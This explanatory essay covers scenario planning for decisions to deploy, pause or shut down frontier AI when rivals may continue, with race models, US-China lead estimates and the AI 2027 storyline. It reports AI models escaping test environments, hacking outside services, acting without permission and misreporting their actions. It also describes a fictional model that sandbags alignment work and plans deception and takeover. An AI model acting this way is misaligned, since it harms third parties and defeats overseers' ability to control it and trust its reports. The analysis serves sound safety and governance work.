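# Scenario planning for decisions to deploy, pause or shut down frontier AI when rivals may not stop

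## What scenario planning is and which decisions it informs

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for decisions when the future is hard to predict. Planners describe several ways events might unfold, then work out how each available choice would fare in each one. American analysts of nuclear war developed the practice after 1945, and oil-company planners took it up in the late 1960s. Researchers now apply it to frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time.

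In the hard case, a developer has worrying evidence about its best model, and a rival some months behind will probably carry on whatever the developer does. Someone has to decide, perhaps within days, whether to release the model, pause work on it or shut it down.

OpenAI was close to this position in August 2026. In July, its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. In response, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, according to its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*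 (2026). At the time of the announcement, it was still holding back its largest planned run, without giving a date, while smaller runs continued.

### Scenario, forecast, contingency plan, war game

A scenario is a described course of possible events, which planners use to test decisions. The classic wording, from Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, is "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". For the case above, a planner might write that the developer pauses in March, that an engineer who changes jobs in April tells the rival why, and that the rival's managers blame the other firm's training method and release their own model in June. The planner need not think this likely. The scenario is useful because it identifies a branching point in April, when the rival's managers could have decided that their own model had the same fault. A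 single detailed, dated sequence is called a storyline, and several contrasting scenarios built to cover the main uncertainties are called a scenario set.

A forecast gives the probability of an event. In the same case, a forecaster might give the rival a 60% chance of matching today's model by the end of September. In October anyone can check whether it did, and over many such forecasts, whether events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Nobody can score a scenario this way. A coherent scenario can also seem more probable than it is.

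A contingency plan is a set of instructions, agreed in advance, for what people will do if a specified event happens. OpenAI adopted a small one that August. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are paged. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

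In a war game, people play the developer, the rival and perhaps a government, and respond to one another's moves. A person trying to win chooses the rival's moves, whereas in a scenario the planner chooses them. A table-top exercise is a looser form of war game, in which players take official roles and discuss how to respond to an invented crisis. The vocabulary overlaps because American naval war gamers, according to OPAnalytics, were starting to use "scenario" in the 1960s for what they had called the "general situation", the state of affairs from which play begins.

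### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn did much to spread scenario planning. He worked at the RAND Corporation, which carried out studies for the US Department of Defense, and became known to the public through *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND* notes that he had left by 1962 to co-found the Hudson Institute. Kahn studied nuclear war, which had almost no history to learn from, and Hudson Institute lists scenarios as useful for creating artificial "case histories" where real ones are scarce. A developer trying to predict how a rival will react to a pause has similarly few real cases to study.

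In *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, Fosbrook (2017) traces how scenario planning moved from nuclear defence projects into business. From 1967, planners at the oil company Shell drew on the Hudson Institute's expertise, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*. One of them, Pierre Wack, later wrote the best-known account of their work.

The first attempts disappointed the people who made them. Wack (1985) reports in *Scenarios* that the French team combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the state's policy on the oil market, to get four scenarios. Managers got only obvious and conflicting advice from these. Wack's remedy was to look for "predetermined elements", things that have already happened but whose effects have yet to arrive. For example, after heavy rain on the upper Ganges, one can predict a flood at Benares some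 days later. The predetermined elements in the oil market included fast-growing demand and the fact that the countries with the largest reserves had little use for more revenue.

In September 1972 Wack's team gave Shell's top management two families of scenarios. In the A family a supply disruption sent prices up sharply. In the B family enough oil turned up, and the team worked out how much luck that would take. They called one version "three miracles". The real disruption came in autumn 1973, about two years before the date in the A scenarios. By then, Wack admits, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the work. He ran the planning himself, so his claim that it prepared the company deserves more caution than this admission does.

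### The usual steps

Practitioners vary the details, but the sequence runs roughly as follows.

1. Name the decision.
2. List the driving forces that could change its outcome.
3. Choose the few that matter most and are least certain.
4. Write scenarios from different combinations of them.
5. Test each option in each scenario.
6. Choose signs to watch, so that people notice early which way events are going.

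For AI, steps two to four take the most work. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, documented how it built the scenarios in its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, with a content cutoff of April 2025. Its staff began with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether any developer leads all others by at least a year and whether a powerful open-weight model exists, meaning one whose files anyone can download and run. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers. The staff discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into about ten groups. Other studies start with far more combinations. Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI governance, describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 factors and 15,116,544 possible combinations, which the researchers reduced to four scenarios by surveying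 experts and clustering their answers.

The futures planners exclude matter as much as the ones they keep. CFG dropped the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because policymakers were more interested in misuse. It also ruled out any future with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, unless a treaty was in force. CFG defines a narrow lead as less than a year, which, taken literally, includes having no lead at all. The rule would then exclude every treaty-free future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone, and an American developer planning around a rival would surely want to keep some of those.

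### Why many planners leave out the probabilities

Wack objected that forecasts are right often enough to earn trust but fail when conditions change sharply, which is when a company most needs them. They fail then because they assume that tomorrow will resemble today. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts for the American economy was 2.1% growth in 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8%.

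AI is also hard to forecast because forecasters like to start from a base rate, the frequency of an event among similar past cases, and many questions about advanced AI have no similar cases. Convergence Analysis collects evidence that this makes forecasts less reliable. Experts' answers shift with the wording of the question. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd only narrowly beat chance. In another tournament, experts and skilled forecasters argued for months about the risk of extinction from AI without converging. However, these results are old and concern remote or unprecedented events. The case for refusing to give a number is weaker for a much more ordinary question, such as whether a rival will match a given model by September, because forecasters can use the record of past leads.

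The objection to refusing to estimate a probability is that the decision implies one anyway. Let *p* be the probability that the worrying evidence reflects a real danger, *C* the loss from a needless pause and *D* the loss from releasing a dangerous model. If a pause averts the harm, pausing has the lower expected loss when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *D*). If *D* is 19 times *C*, the threshold is 5%. A board that accepts that ratio and releases the model without estimating *p* has acted as if *p* were below 5%.

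Defenders of scenarios mostly accept some of this. Convergence Analysis would like a strategy that works in every scenario, but expects most strategies to work only in some, so it concludes that someone has to judge which scenarios are likelier. Wack made such judgments. He called the A family the most likely outcome, and he dismissed the "three miracles" partly because every oil province had to yield the required reserves and Shell's own staff gave each only a 30% chance of doing so.

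### Three decisions that people run together

Deployment means putting a model to use, either internally by the developer or externally for customers and the public. Holding a model back from customers leaves the internal risks in place. The Hugging Face hack happened during an internal test. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models got into four Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation.

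Internal use is largely the developer's own decision. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait before any new model that advances the frontier may help with research on more capable successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would let regulators block training and internal use as well as releases (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). A company can quickly stop using a model internally, but it cannot undo what the model has already contributed to its successor.

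A developer can limit external deployment to some users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, as Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* recounts, and a public version followed months later. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on servers it controls, but not an open-weight model once it is released. When OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman postponed an open-weight model, he said, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," as quoted in Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely*.

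A pause is a stop to training, testing or release that is meant to end when stated conditions are met. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which sometimes acted without permission and was not always honest about what it had done. Within days of that decision, before or after, it separately suspended training of its most powerful models because another model had exploited a flaw in network settings to reach an outside chatbot. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company itself judges when that condition has been met.

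The developer can withhold a release or pause a training run, and a court might order either. The Korea Times reports that Florida's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, has asked for an order barring the company from developing new models without additional safeguards. A company can release a withheld model at any time, since the finished model still exists. It can usually restart a paused run from a saved copy, but it can't recover the lost time.

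**Shutting down a model, a data centre or a network.** Shutdown means ending the operation of something that is running, whether or not anyone later restores it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released only days before. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the letter came from the Commerce Department. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not demand a general shutdown, but Anthropic switched both models off for all customers within hours to be sure of complying.

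Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. It argued that the government was reacting to a minor way around the safety controls, and that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). Disabling a model is technically easy to reverse because the model's files survive.

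Closing a data centre is a blunter measure because it stops every model and every customer's work in the building. The firm that has to close it may not be the developer. Governments could also order the closure if they had the legal power. A wider network has no single owner, so many operators, and probably several states, would have to act together to shut it down or restart it.

### What a rival adds

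The calculation above ignores the rival. Suppose that, if the developer pauses, a rival will release an equally dangerous model with probability *r*, and that this release alone would cause the full harm. Pausing then averts only a share 1 − *r* of the expected harm, and the threshold rises to *C*/(*C* + (1 − *r*)*D*). With *D* still 19 times *C* and *r* at 80%, the board should pause only if it thinks the danger is at least 21% likely, compared with 5% when there is no rival. If the pause prompts the rival to examine its own model more carefully and *r* falls to 50%, the threshold drops below 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the right choice can depend on a guess about the rival.

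A pause also shortens a developer's lead, the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called that "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers from one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months, assuming that the developer learns nothing useful while it waits and that the rival keeps its pace.

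Rivals have behaved in different ways. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pauses are poor evidence that one company followed the other, because each had just had incidents of its own.

Wack handled this kind of uncertainty by considering the other players' points of view. His team worked out what Iran would want as its reserves ran down, and concluded that it would turn from raising output to raising prices. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," he wrote. An AI developer can likewise consider how a rival would see a pause. The rival's managers may take it as a warning about their own model, a chance to win customers, or a pose. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026)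 raised that last suspicion in its headline, with the question of whether the slowdown was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that pacing has to be "predictable" and "verifiable". Verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement, directly affects what a rival believes. Publicity does too, because a rival that doesn't know about a pause can neither exploit it nor take it as a warning.

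## The argument that stopping hands the lead to a rival

Many people who oppose a pause think a rival will carry on anyway, so they see no point in asking how the rival would see one. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The rival is close behind.
2. It will not stop if we do.
3. Whoever gets there first keeps a lasting benefit, the first-mover advantage.
4. The rival's system would be no safer than ours.
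5. So we should not stop.

Dario Amodei holds a moderate version of this argument. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an essay in which he writes that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". He would slow down only as much as that lead allows. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes the stronger claim that a one-sided moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all mental work) would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), quotes this claim to dispute it. Some developers have also built the argument into their safety policies with a competitor clause, which makes their commitments depend on what other developers do.

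### How close the rival is

Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so outsiders can test them. Testers usually find the closed model (one whose files the developer keeps) that the newest open model matches, and give the closed model's age as the lead. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at hacking as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

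The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In one AISI test of 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a Claude model from February, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, nevertheless judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be right, because models improve a lot in four months at the current pace.

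Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap in general ability at four months for the first part of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka used scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind in early December. Kimi scores 47 on that firm's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which also gives an estimate that the gap could widen to nine months.

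The hardware gap is far wider. Using satellite images, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, they counted and measured the cooling equipment, worked out how much heat it could remove, inferred the electrical power from that, and then used Huawei's sales to estimate the chips inside. They put the total at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. About 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How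 far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia.

Comparing two sites is a poor way to compare two countries' total compute, though. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China as a whole has about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, of which Horinger would be 3%. That total is accurate only to within an order of magnitude, because outsiders don't know how many chips smugglers bring in or how much capacity Chinese firms rent abroad.

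The figures in months also have limitations. They measure past gaps, whereas someone deciding on a pause needs to know how long the rival will take to catch up from now. They cover only released models, and both sides may have better unreleased ones. They compare open models with closed ones, which only roughly matches a comparison of China with America. Raschka, for example, puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, further back than China's Kimi. Finally, benchmark scores don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run or what its army does with them.

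People's beliefs about the lead also don't seem to be based on the measurements. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, any lead can be judged too small. The people Qian asked listed Chinese strengths instead, most of which Qian thinks matter little for the length of a pause. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but it lacks the advanced chips to use it on. And of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

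A three-month lead is a reason not to pause for six months, but a much weaker reason not to delay for six weeks, as Anthropic did. An American company's nearest rival is another American company, and one American law could stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at once. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top of Epoch AI's capability index in October, and that Google was the closest to them it had been since February.

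### What being first is worth

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the front-runner in AI could gain a lasting advantage. On this view, once AI systems do most AI research, the speed of progress depends on how good those systems are, so the front-runner improves fastest and its lead grows. The front-runner then uses its lead to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, or missile defences good enough to end nuclear deterrence. With these it can easily disarm its opponents and shut down their AI programmes. If all this is right, a lead of a few months could be enough to secure a lasting advantage.

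It is too early to test most of this, but one prediction can now be partly tested. In a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. The leading American developers have so far kept overtaking one another. But the prediction was about a group of companies, and Chinese developers are still behind that group, so it may still be true that they won't catch up.

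The doctrine also depends on the winner being able to control the AI it has built, and a developer with worrying evidence about its own model has reason to doubt that it can.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, note that developers who are behind may benefit from the front-runner's work. One way to do so is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese developers are widely believed to have advanced this way, though several of them deny it. To the extent that they have, releasing an American model speeds them up, and withholding it slows them down too. So a developer that withholds a release but keeps working internally may lose little of its lead.

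### Whose system would be more dangerous

GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its developer, Z.ai, also cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. This is decent evidence that the rival's system is worse for misuse.

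Refusals are much weaker evidence about loss of control, in which a system acts against its own developer's wishes. The models that hacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's.

The argument also doesn't establish that continuing is safer. If the rival is certain to build a system exactly as dangerous as ours, stopping leaves the danger unchanged. Safety is a reason to continue only if the rival's system would be more dangerous than ours and our finishing first would prevent the harm it would do. If finishing first doesn't prevent that harm, our system adds its own risk. For example, if ours carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and the rival's carries an independent 12% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe with both running is 1 − 0.90 × 0.88, or about 21%, compared with 12% if only the rival's is running.

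So the premise about safety depends on a very strong version of the premise about being first. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explicitly assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one. Its author adds in the comments that if a loser's system can still cause a catastrophe, mutual pausing becomes the only stable outcome once the risk is high enough.

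### What racing does to safety

Each system becomes riskier if its developers hurry, because they take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model of this effect that later work builds on.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability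 mostly decides the race, so reducing safety adds little to a team's chance of winning.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing increases its expected payoff by *s* × *e*. But it also adds ε/*n* to the chance that it wins and its system fails. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases.

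If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones. If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two matters, and the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. This fits Amodei's wish for as large a lead as possible, but halving the enmity would improve safety as much as doubling the lead.

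With *µ* at 1.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that can't tell whether it is behind has no special reason to take more risk, but two teams that can see they are nearly level both do. How hostile the teams are determines whether it is worse for them to know only their own position or everyone's.

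If that carries over to the real race, publishing any estimate of the gap between America and China does some harm, at least when the estimate shows a small gap. I would not treat this as a strong argument for secrecy, because secrecy makes agreements harder to reach, as the paper notes in passing.

The model is also limited in that no team can stop, precautions always slow a team down, and a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a rival it hates.

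### Whether the rival would stop

The evidence that China would keep going if America stopped is mostly evidence of ambition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. Shortly afterwards Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and over $53 billion of investment, which the American Enterprise Institute took as proof that a moratorium would be one-sided. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* recounts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already called a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024. But Wu was responding to an America that was racing, so his announcement is weak evidence about what China would do if America stopped.

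Game theorists distinguish two versions of this problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer a joint stop to a joint race. In an assurance game (also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma), each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to continue if the other continues. Promises to stop have little effect in a prisoner's dilemma unless someone enforces them, whereas in an assurance game each side mainly needs to believe that the other will stop.

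Abraham and colleagues work out when two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking on most tasks, are in a prisoner's dilemma and when they are in an assurance game. The first to build it gets *A* and the second gets *B*. Two equally careful countries have even chances of being first. If one speeds up alone, the careful one's chance drops to *x*. If either speeds up, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that speeds up against a careful rival therefore gains (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and in an assurance game if it is smaller. With *A* at 100, *B* at 40 and *x* at 0.3, the gain equals the loss when *c* is 12.

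In this model, a country always does better by speeding up if its rival is already doing so. This follows from the somewhat doubtful assumption that both countries bear the full cost *c* even if the careful one wins, so one country's caution does nothing to reduce the danger.

The report also considers a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to speed up permanently if the other cheats. The threat works when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and both countries do better in the meantime if both are cautious than if both race. Each country must also be able to notice cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so heavily.

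The LessWrong post has a simpler test for whether the race is an assurance game. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss in a catastrophe and *p* the probability of catastrophe, all compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Building it while the other side holds off is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. This is negative, and the race is an assurance game, when *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

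The harm of *losing* is not part of that test, but it matters in the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues because the agreement there is different. Neither side can lose if both agree not to build, but one will still come second if they agree to build carefully. A pause is meant to end, so it is closer to the second kind of agreement, and both sides again have reason to fear losing.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race are also reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, then a state about to lose the race has strong reason to attack before it loses. They conclude that a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the system and of damage to liberal democracy, and that rational states face a trust dilemma. The conclusion depends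 on states seeing those dangers, because a government that believes in the military advantage but not the risks will keep racing.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues try to find how bad a catastrophe must look before a selfish state would pause. Their model has two states, a front-runner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. Pausing here means going slowly for the sake of safety, so a paused state can still win. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins and zero if a paused state wins. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A catastrophe harms each state by *C*, which can be greater than 1. The chance of winning depends on the front-runner's lead and on how uncertain the technology is.

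Under the paper's formulas, two evenly matched states both race if *C* is below about 1.6, assuming the winner takes all and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale). Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, where a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed is then less likely to decide who wins.

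When one state has a lead, the two states pause at different values of *C*. If the lead is large enough for the front-runner to win 88% of the time when both behave alike, the front-runner will pause whatever its rival does once *C* passes about 1.4. The laggard, which has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners, keeps racing against a paused front-runner until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the front-runner stops and the rival doesn't, as opponents of a moratorium fear, but racing would leave the front-runner worse off. Widening the lead also makes the laggard harder to bring into a joint pause.

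The 15% figure could easily be wrong. It comes from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes of this sort. Using 5% instead raises the lower limit for evenly matched states from 1.6 to 2.9. In the model, states move only once, agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and each act as a single rational decision-maker, without elections or lobbies. The race ends when one of them succeeds.

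The paper also claims that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe. Its evidence is open letters, polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the founding of safety institutes, but signing a declaration is much easier for a government than stopping. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition. The mathematics establishes the narrower but still useful conclusion that self-interest does not always favour racing. Whether it does in a given case depends on quantities that people can argue about.

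### The probability hidden in the story

In an invented example, a developer that continues runs a 10% risk of catastrophe. The risk is 3% if the developer and its rival both stop, but 12% if the developer stops alone, because the rival is less careful. If the rival continues with probability *q* after the developer stops, the risk from stopping is 12*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 + 9*q*, in percent. Stopping is therefore less risky than continuing as long as *q* is below about 78%.

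Suppose also that losing to the rival would be as bad as 5 more points of risk. The total for pausing becomes 3 + 14*q*, and the limit falls to 50%. A developer who thinks the rival is 60% likely to continue should pause under the first set of figures but carry on under the second.

A story in which the rival continues implicitly sets *q* to 1. Pausing then scores 12 or 17 against 10 and seems to be a mistake, but that result follows from the writer's choice of plot.

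On these figures the two sides are in an assurance game, because stopping is better when the rival stops (a 3% risk against 10%). It would become a prisoner's dilemma only if finishing first against a stopped rival were worth more than 7 percentage points of risk. If the developer is far enough ahead to pause, fix its model and still finish first, the risk of stopping alone might be 9% instead of 12%. Pausing would then be better even if the rival were certain to continue, leaving aside any harm from losing the race.

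### What Washington and Beijing have said

Recent evidence about *q* for the United States and China consists mostly of remarks after summits. After a meeting in September 2026, the American side announced an AI dialogue between the two governments and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after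 the talks included that agreement.

None of these remarks commits either country to slowing its developers, and either government can later give its own account of an unwritten promise. The remarks should therefore change an estimate of *q* only a little. The incident channel may be more useful, because a government could use it to explain a pause, and the evidence behind it, before the other side guesses at a motive.

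### What a state can do about a rival

A state with good evidence that a rival will deploy a dangerous system within a couple of years can accept the deployment, negotiate or use coercion.

Accepting the rival's lead avoids a conflict, but it lets the rival decide what precautions to take and how to use the system. Great powers rarely like that, though they have tolerated it before. The United States, for example, did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it from getting the atomic bomb.

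Before deployment, negotiators would have to agree on how safe the system must be and what its owner may do with it. Agreeing on uses may be harder. Almost nobody wants an uncontrollable system, but a rival may find a controllable one just as alarming if its owner means to use it for weapons research. Each side would also want checks, such as data centre inspections, chip counts, staff interviews and whistleblower protection.

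A state can coerce a rival by imposing financial or trade sanctions or cutting off its access to rented computing power. More aggressively, it can steal the rival's model, sabotage its data centre or, at the extreme, threaten military strikes. Each step invites retaliation, and coercion will often delay a determined rival without stopping it. The Stuxnet computer worm, an American and Israeli operation, wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges but only delayed the programme. American chip controls are already a mild form of coercion. According to Tom's Hardware, Z.ai has pushed back its releases because tighter rules on renting chips reduced its access to them.

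A state can combine these options, for instance by using sanctions to gain time for talks, though the sanctions may end the talks. Whichever it chooses, it needs an accurate estimate of the rival's progress. The United States lacked one in the late 1950s, when it armed itself against a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.

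## Detailed storylines used as plans

A policy such as "pause if the model looks dangerous, unless a rival is too close" leaves out who decides, on what evidence, and what the rival does the week after. Anyone who writes a dated storyline has to supply these details, but each one makes the whole storyline less likely to come true. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped write the best-known AI storyline, accepts this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) because working events out in detail gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even unlikely ones.

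Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has published two long storylines. The first, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), attempts to predict how a race to superintelligence would go. The second, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026 and describes what the American and Chinese governments should do instead. The group wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking at each point what would follow, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They also drew on about 25 table-top exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

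### The vote on Agent-4

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, in the AI race. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 doing its research and making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reader knows this, but OpenBrain's staff have only indirect signs of it. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as though they had been doing the work badly on purpose. Probes that read the model's internal activity keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover. Experiments on deliberately misaligned models suggest that OpenBrain's methods would not reliably catch real misalignment.

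The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, bring back its predecessor Agent-3, and use Agent-3 to design a more transparent system. Opponents answer that the probes give false alarms and that DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the press. The government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company, and the committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

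Each sign has an innocent explanation, so the committee's conclusion depends heavily on whether it considers the signs together or one at a time. Suppose its members start out 10% confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, and each of three independent signs is three times as likely if it is misaligned as if it isn't. Together the signs raise the probability to 75%, because odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by 27 are 3 to 1. A member who explains away each sign and forgets it before considering the next stays at 10%. If the signs have a common cause, such as a fault in the tests, the right figure is between 10% and 75%.

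The two-month gap also understates OpenBrain's lead. DeepCent is where OpenBrain was two months earlier, but it is moving at about half the pace, so it would need roughly four months to cover the same ground. In August, before Agent-4, AI was speeding up OpenBrain's algorithmic research 25-fold and DeepCent's tenfold. If OpenBrain went back to Agent-3 and kept half of that speed-up, it would still move faster than DeepCent, at least for a while. The committee treats the safety team's proposal as giving up the lead, but by the story's figures it would give up only part of it.

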